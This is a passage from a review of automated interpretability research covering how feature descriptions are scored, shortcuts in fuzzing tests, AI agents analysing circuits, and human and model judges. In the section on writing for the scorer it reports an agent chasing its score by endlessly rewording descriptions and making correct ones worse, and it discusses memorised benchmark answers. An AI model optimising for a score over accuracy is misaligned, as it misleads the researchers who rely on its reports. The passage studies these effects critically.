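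The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, so the descriptions often predicted activations that did not occur and missed about half of those that did. Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score. A strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 had similar simulation scores, but users still could not have found the most accurate of these descriptions by picking the highest scores.

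Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how a wrong description can get a perfect score. A neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones. The strongest passages all contain "2000", which fits, so the mistake affects the score only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

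$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The audit also tested whether the described neurons affect the model's behaviour. This test was not limited to descriptions with high scores. It covered descriptions about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together make up 27% of the collection. The tasks were converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. Huang and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with 2024. If the selected neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with the ones from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

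On most tasks, replacing the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions pointed to had about as much effect as replacing random neurons. The exception was numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. When the team instead chose neurons by measuring how closely their activations followed the concept, replacing them had a far larger effect on every task. So the model contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

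These results concern GPT-4 in 2023 and single neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features. The audit also found vague wording, a problem that applies more widely. More than 30% of the descriptions contained "related to", and many used "specifically", as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". That description leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. A scorer can't ask the writer and has to guess, so two scorers may give the same description very different scores.

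### Scoring without the description

The construction of some test items also reveals the answer. Chen, who had found such a shortcut in OpenAI's simulation test, found more in fuzzing tests. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, and 91% of the activating passages have their strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that accepts a passage whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the description, reached 97.9% balanced accuracy over 500 random features, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the actual scoring. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the wrong marks were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%.

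Delphi has a similar flaw. In 32-token passages, the version Chen tested in 2026 marks the token at index 24 in every incorrectly marked passage but in only 4.3% of correctly marked ones. A rule that checks only this position told the two apart with 97.8% accuracy.

Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi's fuzzing test, which may have had the same flaw. But a scorer that exploited the flaw would give every description a high score, and the researchers' descriptions scored only 58.9%, so Haiku was not doing this. Chen likewise found little sign that language models follow the shortcuts. Only 16 items per scorer had a correct answer that differed from the middle-token rule's, and the models rarely followed the rule on those. A planned test found no clear evidence that these shortcuts change the ranking of features.

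A second flaw in Delphi could have given the AI methods a small advantage. Of the 50 activating passages in a feature's test, 10 had also been exemplars for its description. If the 2026 study had this overlap too, Haiku wrote Delphi's descriptions from exemplars that included some of the test passages. But even if the overlap changed all ten passages from wrong to right, balanced accuracy would rise by only 10 points, much less than the 27-point gap between Delphi and the researchers.

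Random variation is a bigger problem for anyone comparing descriptions of a single feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured it by scoring the same features repeatedly and calculating

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. ICC values below 0.5 count as poor. When the team drew a new random set of activating passages, the ICC for detection was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on another, so a feature's score depended mostly on which passages were drawn. Average scores were much steadier, which makes the averages over 27 features more reliable than the count of features won.

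Rewording a description affected fuzzing scores a great deal (ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27) and detection scores less (0.82 and 0.93). The detection result is compatible with Haiku's trouble with feature 1, because the rewordings kept the same content, while the human description of that feature added new cases and conditions.

Chen also tested directly whether scores can be used to identify the better of two descriptions, using 49 features that each have at least two descriptions on Neuronpedia. When Chen split each feature's test passages into two halves, the highest-scoring description differed between the halves for 25% to 31% of the features, compared with about 52% if the descriptions were picked at random. With only ten passages per feature, the scores contained some information about which description was better, but not enough to determine this for an individual feature.

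### Describing what a feature does

None of these scoring improvements would help with feature 11, because its most important property is its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested two ways to describe such effects with little compute. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into next-word scores, which gives a list of words the feature promotes. The second raises the feature's activation on a few prompts and records which words become more likely. GPT-4o mini then turns each word list into a description.

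The team compared these with ordinary exemplar-based descriptions on two tests. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, the team steered the model with the feature and with two random others. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

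Exemplar-based descriptions generally did better on the input test, and output-based ones did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the exemplar-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two new methods. Transluce's descriptions, which its method had picked for their high simulation scores, did best of all on the input test, but the output-based descriptions did better than them on the output test.

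Showing the describing model both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results. One feature's exemplars are sentences about business competition, and the feature promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither list would suggest alone. The team compared exemplar-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features by hand and found them similar for 41. For another 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects of the feature and gave a fuller account when combined.

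Another result in the paper closely resembles what happened with feature 1. The team joined the separate descriptions of each feature into one text. On one group of Llama-3.1-8B features, exemplar-based descriptions passed the input test 56% of the time. Adding the two output-based descriptions, with the original text unchanged, lowered the pass rate to 39%. On one group of GPT-2 features, it fell from 40% to 24%. The rates probably fell because the model wrote some of its test sentences about what the feature promotes, and those sentences did not activate the feature. On the output test, the same additions raised the Llama pass rate from 50% to 56%. A fuller description can therefore score worse on one test and better on another, and neither change shows that the description became less accurate.

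Gur-Arieh and colleagues also asked six graduate students to rate descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. The students mostly agreed with the automatic tests, preferring exemplar-based descriptions for inputs, output-based ones for outputs, and combined ones for both. The output-based descriptions did slightly worse than expected for outputs, perhaps because people find it hard to spot small changes across many generated texts. The students judged the exemplar-based descriptions against the same data that GPT-4o mini had used to write them, which partly accounts for the result for inputs. The evaluation supports using two tests, but it does not compare people with AI systems as writers because the students wrote no descriptions.

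### Writing for the scorer

The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built could check its score while it worked, and this changed how it used its time. On feature 7, it spent five rounds testing four theories, then reworded its description 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. In several other runs, it found a correct description partway through and kept revising until the description was worse.

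As with SASC's five candidates, the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If rewording alone shifts the score randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 45 equally good versions will score about 2.2 points above the average, and the agent will record this as an improvement.

The score also influenced which evidence the agent looked for. Its steering tool was mainly for finding features like number 11, but the agent rarely used it, because describing a feature's effect on the output did not raise the detection or fuzzing score. As the developers revised the agent's instructions to raise its scores, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that did no investigating, but tried several writing strategies and kept the highest-scoring description, outscored both Delphi and the agent.

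None of this required any training. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write descriptions that score well. The model produces several candidate descriptions of a feature, and another model writes texts to match each one. A candidate's score is the feature's strongest activation on any of those texts. The team then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate over a plausible one that scored lower, and repeats the process once.

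This fixed some obvious errors. For one Llama feature, GPT-5 had suggested third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text based on that description did not activate it. The trained model suggested film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing three such titles activated the feature strongly. But because only the strongest activation counts, the training does not reward the model for covering everything else the feature responds to. The text with the three titles activated the feature about four times as strongly as any passage in Neuronpedia's records. He and colleagues count this as a success, but it could also mean that the training favours unusually powerful triggers, which may reveal little about how the feature behaves in ordinary text.

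The training results suggest that the descriptions partly improved and partly became tailored to the measure used in training. On one set of Llama features, the first round of training raised the success rate of texts written from the descriptions by 26%, but this measure is very close to what the training rewarded. Scores on the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which also relies on newly written sentences, rose by about 20 points. Scores on their output test, which the training did not target, rose by only 5 points.

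Other researchers have tried to give the writer better feedback. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several descriptions of a feature, designs experiments to choose between them, and revises them based on the activations it measures. It did better than earlier methods both at predicting activations and at producing text that activates the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, to catch descriptions that are too broad.

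Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best result a rule can achieve without using the description. Chen also repeated a test with descriptions swapped between features. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the right descriptions and 0.01 when given swapped ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions' content.

These measures make it harder to get a high score with a vague or lucky description, but they would not have changed the agent's behaviour on feature 11. The agent already had a tool for finding the feature's effect on the output, and it would have had a reason to use that tool if its score had included an output test like the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed.

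## Can agents carry out a whole interpretability analysis?

A description of one component rarely explains how a model does a task. Researchers also have to work out what each part of a circuit contributes and how the parts affect one another, which usually takes several people a long time. Four studies from 2026 gave AI agents some of this work. The agents often produced sensible accounts, but people always supplied the circuit, the concept or the test prompts. Running experiments helped in some studies, but letting the agent choose its own experiments made little difference. None of the studies had people and agents analyse the same model side by side. Where there was a human reference, it was an answer that researchers had worked out beforehand.

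### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with experts, testing an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits.

| Task | Example | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Same kind of sentence | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
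| Greater than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" (33 or later) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 layer blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" (O) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The contents of one box from a list | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

For each circuit, the agent received 20 prompts and the list of components, and it studied the components one at a time. One of its tools, the logit lens, turns a component's output directly into next-word predictions. Another, activation patching, replaces the component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes. A third returns how strongly a head attends to each earlier word, and a fourth lists word positions so the agent can target its experiments at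 particular words. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose its next experiments, often with prompts of its own. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups by comparing their descriptions, without running more experiments.

A good example of the results is the agent's work on a GPT-2 head that experts call a "name mover" because it copies a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. The agent saw that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and predicts that person's name. The agent then tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action, which is a fair summary of its behaviour.

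However, the agent credited this one head with work that several heads share. In the published account, other heads detect which name occurs twice and steer the name mover away from it. The agent had no step for testing how one head affects another, so it could hardly have discovered this. It produced a sorted list of descriptions, which is useful but does not explain how the circuit works.

### Choosing experiments made little difference

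Averaged over repeated runs, the agent came fairly close to the experts on all three measures of agreement but usually didn't match them fully. GPT-5 judged two of the measures.

A one-shot system did about as well as the agent. Claude received results from the same kinds of experiment on 10 prompts, with the patching prompts chosen at random, and wrote each description in a single pass. This is a stronger baseline than a method that reads only exemplars, because its evidence includes interventions on the model. The comparison therefore shows how much the agent gained by choosing its own experiments, which on these circuits was almost nothing. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built for SAE features also failed to beat a one-shot method.

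Some of the agreement with experts was also easy to achieve. In the greater-than circuit, the experts' two groups are the attention heads and the layer blocks, so sorting the components by type would reproduce them. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 entries belong to one group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would be right 62.5% of the time.

Handling each word position separately also made the sorting stage somewhat easier, because the experts' groups tend to follow position. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, the previous-token heads are the only group at their position, so Claude had no other group to confuse them with.

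### When the published answer is wrong

A system can also lose marks for a correct description if the reference label is wrong, as with the doubtful "previous-token" label in Pythia. This problem is bigger in the entity-tracking circuit, whose largest group is 40 "value fetcher" heads. These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The agent and the one-shot system both described some of them differently, so Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 heads attended most to the correct object in at least half of the prompts. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first more than half the time.

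The label has some basis. One of the example prompts lists seven objects, so a head that picked among them at random would attend most to the correct one about 14% of the time, and all but three of the heads did better than that. But many of them only tend to fetch the correct object, and an agent that said so could have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

### Did the model remember the answers?

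Claude had memorized some of the answers, most clearly for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. From memory, it listed 16 of the circuit's 18 heads under their correct roles. It could have scored about 89% by reciting this list during the test.

This was hard to detect from the agent's work because Claude didn't mention recognizing the task, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, and both systems still made mistakes on this circuit. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of it.

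A separate problem is that an agent can guess the published answer. Claude said it did not recognize the entity-tracking circuit, but from one example prompt it often outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Anyone who knows how such models usually work could make a similar guess.

To find out whether Claude was using its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They replaced each result on the indirect-object task with

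$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Both systems' scores fell little while $\alpha$ was at or below 0.7 and dropped substantially above it. If Claude had only been reciting, its score would have stayed high even at $\alpha = 1$, so the test rules out pure recitation.

The small effect of moderate noise can be explained without assuming that Claude relied on memory. If the logit lens gives the correct name a probability of 0.9, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the name still has a probability of about 0.45, and so does a random word from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Claude could easily tell which of the two was meaningful, especially since names would recur across prompts.

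The drop at high noise doesn't rule out that memory played a part in the ordinary runs. Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have ignored what it remembered when shuffled results contradicted the published account. With real results, memory and evidence usually agree, so this test can't separate them. A better test would renumber the heads, so that the remembered list was wrong but the evidence was still good.

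### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. One part of a head's weights (KQ) determines where the head attends, and another part (OV) determines what information it passes on. The team swapped each part separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts. The distance between two heads is

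$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far a swap changes the model's next-word probabilities.

The team then scored each set of groups with the silhouette score. For one head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

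$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the circuit is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The greater-than circuit drops out, since its heads form a single group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
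|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average on all five circuits, although the difference on coloured objects was negligible. The agent scored higher than the one-shot system on two circuits and lower on three, so this test shows no clear advantage from autonomy.

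The agent's best run beat the experts on three circuits, but it had 15 attempts at each and the experts had one. On acronyms, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17, and the best of 15 independent draws would be about 1.74 standard deviations above the average, or 0.28. The actual best was 0.30. A user could still legitimately run the agent 15 times and keep the highest-scoring groups, because computing the score doesn't require an expert. Higher-scoring groups also tended to match the experts' groups more closely on four of the five circuits, but on the Pythia circuit the two were almost unrelated.

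Even the experts' scores are low, so either the heads they grouped together are only loosely related in function or swapping heads is a rough measure of shared function. I suspect the scores are low at least partly because of the measure, since two heads in different layers could do the same job on information that the model encodes differently, and swapping them would then disrupt both.

 The test also covers only the groups, so an agent could sort the heads correctly, describe them wrongly and still score well.

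### Circuits that no one has published

Khan and colleagues used 84 small circuits with known answers, which avoided the problems of memorized answers and expert mistakes. Each circuit began as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer. Retraining then made the weights more like those of an ordinary model while preserving each component's function. The circuits have 163 components in total, about two each.

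The agent HyVE observes a component, writes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. At the end, it gives each component one of five role tags, describes it, and says what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

| Model | Correct role tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
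|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role tag results are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common tag for the component's type would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). Three of the five tags apply only to layer blocks, and the other two only to attention heads. The description scores are more informative, and even the best one leaves a lot of room for improvement.

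This study has the clearest evidence that experiments help. Without the testing stage, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. GPT-5.4's share fell by only 3 points. It wrote the soundest test plans of the four models, but nearly half of its code runs failed, so it often got no usable evidence.

This can be reconciled with the results on the six published circuits, where the agent did no better than a one-shot system. That one-shot system still received the results of interventions, while HyVE without its testing stage did not. Together, the two studies suggest that intervening on the model is useful, and that a standard set of interventions may work about as well as ones the agent chooses.

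Giving an agent more freedom can lead to less testing. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which used the same underlying model as HyVE but followed no fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but did worse on the individual components. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

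The team also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They used their own interventions to work out reference roles for the circuit's 10 components. Three people graded the agents' descriptions.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description score on the artificial circuits but did worst on this real one. The circuit includes components whose output points to the right answer but that have little effect on the model's prediction, and Gemini often mistook them for causes of that prediction. The exact figures mean little with a single circuit of 10 components, but they show that good results on artificial circuits don't guarantee good results on a real one.

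### Finding a feature and then describing it

The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* starts with a request, such as a search for features related to Spanish, whereas both circuit studies started with a list of components. One agent runs several groups of prompts through the model and looks for features that activate much more on one group than on the others. A second agent then tests competing descriptions of a chosen feature, ranks them on seven measures, and revises them up to four times.

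The paper reports that a revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These figures don't show a clear win over one-shot descriptions, because each contest had one first draft and four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

The revisions may still have helped a little with Gemini and Claude. If the four revisions were nearly identical, they would tend to win or lose together, and the first draft should have won more than 20% of the contests. Revising seems not to have helped with GPT-4o mini. In that model's largest run, on 1,500 features, the first draft ranked first 39% of the time and the last revision 18%. In a cost test with the same model, the full process cost 34 times as much as a single draft, but still less than a cent per feature.

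The study's only human reference is an analysis of a small network trained on Python code. Researchers had spent about a day working out by hand how the network closes quotation marks, and had identified four important neurons. The system found two of the four in under two minutes. But its developers had chosen the 16 categories of prompt, which included strings in single quotes and strings in double quotes, so people had already done part of the search. One of the missed neurons responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so a method that looks for differences between the categories will miss it. The system also didn't explain how the neurons work together, which was the point of the original analysis.

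### Ten agents and an expert reference

In September, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale how well agents search for features, in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They gave ten agents 20 tasks each and ran every task three times. In each task, the agent had to find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, among the 131,072 features in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write their own texts and see which features activated on them.

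The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways. Rank measures how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept, with the expert reference set at 100. Selectivity measures how well it separates those texts from others. Steering measures how much of the concept appears in the model's writing when the feature's direction is added to its activations. These are the results for the reference and six of the agents:

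| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |

The "expert" here is a fixed list of features, not a group of people doing the same tasks. The list had an advantage, because the team had checked its features on the texts it later used for scoring, which the agents never saw. The large gap in steering is also hard to interpret because the agents' tool returned only activations and ranks, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it.

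The reference is also not always the best available choice. For real-estate listings, its feature had a steering effect of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two features that agents chose reached 0.90 and 0.94. However, those two made 33% and 53% of the model's answers incoherent or badly repetitive.

The agents had more trouble judging candidates than finding them. Claude Opus 5 had the reference feature among its candidates in 57 of its 60 runs. It chose that feature in 25 runs, and in another 27 it tested it but picked a different one. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, but others were plain misreadings. In one run on Portuguese, it submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on its English text (4.50) than on its Portuguese text (3.81), and that feature scored zero for steering.

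The same model could also test a feature very well. For the concept of cats, it found a feature that activated on sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it responded to the letters "cat" instead of the animal.

Running more experiments didn't reliably lead to better choices. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 different texts per task and came seventh of the ten, while Kimi K3 wrote about 39 and came first.

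### How much have newer models helped?

*SAEScientist-Bench* includes two pairs of older and newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.5. Both gains are small compared with the 20-point gap between the best agent and the reference, and neither is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The two GPT models also ran in different coding tools, which may explain some of the difference in their scores.

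Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between their overall scores and a general index of model ability, but they tested only four models, and a random ordering of four would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six. The gap between Qwen and the other models on the artificial circuits shows that a better model clearly helps when the starting model is weak. Among the strongest models, there is little evidence of steady improvement on this kind of work.

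None of these studies repeated the test on the six published circuits with a newer model. The results would be hard to interpret, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on the published analyses, and perhaps on the paper in which Haklay and colleagues printed the answers. A fairer test would give experts and agents a new circuit at the same time, before anyone had published an explanation of it.

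## Who can judge a description, and does it help its reader?

Someone judging a finished description only has to check whether the pattern it gives fits the component's behaviour, not think of the pattern themselves. A person who could never describe a neuron may therefore be able to judge a description of it, provided the task requires only knowledge they have. A more practical test is whether reading the description lets people predict what the component will do.

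### Judging pictures instead of neurons

Crowd workers usually judge a neuron's description by rating how well it fits the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. One neuron they study in the image classifier ResNet-50 activates on both trains and invertebrates. If the images that activated it most strongly all showed trains, workers would approve of "trains", which misses the invertebrates. They would also approve of "vehicles", which misses the invertebrates and is too broad.

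*Beyond Top Activations*, whose final version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, showed workers a description and 15 images and had them tick the images that matched it. The workers did not see the neuron's activations and did not need to know anything about neural networks. The team then correlated the workers' labels with the neuron's activations, including weak ones, so descriptions that were too broad or too narrow scored lower.

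Having three workers label each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set costs about $600 per description. The results are also very sensitive to mistakes, and the workers got about 23% of their ratings wrong. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images. If a majority of three workers decides each label, the images labelled as showing the concept would include about 6,700 that don't show it and 43 that do.

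The team cut the number of images first. A small random sample would probably contain no example of a rare concept, so they favoured images where both the activation and the presence of the concept were far from average. Nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, but SigLIP, a cheap model that matches images with text, can estimate it. The chance of drawing image $x$ was

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

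where $p$ gives every image the same chance. The team then weighted each image by $p(x)/q(x)$. An image that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counted a tenth as much, so the uneven sampling did not bias the result. This method, called importance sampling, needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

They also made better use of each rating. If $k$ of $m$ workers tick an image, and each worker errs at rate $\eta$, then

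$$\text{odds that the concept is present} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2k-m}$$

With an error rate of 23% and a prior probability of 5%, two ticks out of three ratings give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three ticks give 66%. The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. This step cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

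Together, the two methods cut the cost of judging 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for three ratings on each of 180 images per description, at 0.4 cents a rating.

How much importance sampling helps depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. Importance sampling reduced the average error of the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, but the error was still 27% for concepts it could barely recognize. Specialist concepts, such as an early sign of disease on an X-ray, could easily be among those SigLIP barely recognizes.

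### A simple method beats the agent

The team compared five methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers. Two methods, MAIA (running on GPT-4o) and Describe-and-Dissect, use language models to write free text. The other three choose from existing concepts. One of these, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept per neuron.

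The table gives the average correlations, first using the same prior for every image and then using SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
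| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the columns that use SigLIP's estimates probably overstate its performance, because a model from the same family helped choose its descriptions. Some of the rise in those columns is legitimate, since better labels contain less noise and noise lowers every correlation. Still, the columns with the same prior are the safer guide. In them, its lead over MAIA is statistically significant on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant on either.

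MAIA may have lost for several reasons. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods produce descriptions that are too specific because they concentrate on the strongest activations. They also found these methods less consistent. MAIA produced one of the best descriptions in the study, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but sometimes it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which gives a worker nothing to look for. Linear Explanations also had an advantage because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, which the test measured.

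None of the methods did well. Even with SigLIP, the best average score was only about 0.2, although several ViT-B/16 neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.5. The team suggests that language-model methods might do better on SAE features, whose strongest activations are more representative. Nobody wrote descriptions by hand for this study, so it ranks the automatic methods but doesn't show how an expert would have done.

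### When the judge doesn't know the subject

*Beyond Top Activations* warns that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge. This could happen even if workers have no bias against complicated wording, because they may not know enough to apply the description. One of the ViT-B/16 neurons seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. A worker who can't tell an ibex from an antelope will tick the wrong images, and the correlation will fall even if "Alpine ibex" is exactly right. "Animals with horns" is less accurate but easier to apply, and might score higher.

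The workers' agreement was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.19 for descriptions of neurons in ViT-B/16 and 0.27 for those in ResNet-50. On a separate set of clearer concepts, used to check the method, it was 0.40. When three of the paper's authors labelled images for the same concepts, their agreement was 0.77.

Hiring better raters may cost less than it seems. By the formula above, a tick multiplies the odds by 3.3 if the rater errs 23% of the time, as the workers did, and by 19 if the rater errs 5% of the time. The workers took about 15 seconds for 15 images, so at that speed one careful person could label all 180 images for a description in three minutes. Medical images would take much longer, but a radiologist could label them without learning anything about neurons.

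### How well do model judges agree with people?

Most of the larger studies use a language model as the judge. Researchers check these models by comparing their judgments with people's, but a single agreement percentage can be misleading.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, used GPT-5-mini as a judge. GPT-5-mini read a description of a feature and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. The feature's score was the share of correct predictions. To check the judge, three annotators did the same task for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between its feature scores and theirs was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

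Both figures can be right, because the features' scores were very similar. Across the SAEs in the paper, the average score was between 0.88 and 0.92. When nearly every feature scores close to 14 out of 15, one or two different answers are enough to change the ranking. If the two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{2\sigma^2}$$

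A mismatch rate of 2.7% means about 12 mismatches per annotator, or 0.4 per feature, and each one shifts a score by 1/15. If the mismatches go in random directions, the mean squared difference is $0.4 \times (1/15)^2 \approx 0.0018$. A correlation of 0.74 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 between features, which is less than one passage out of 15. If the standard deviation had been 0.15, the same 12 mismatches would have given a correlation of 0.96.

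GPT-5-mini's average scores are therefore more trustworthy than its ranking of individual features. A second check by Jin and colleagues supports this. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the average score for each of five kinds of SAE changed by less than one point, and the order of the five stayed the same. The two models' scores for individual features correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

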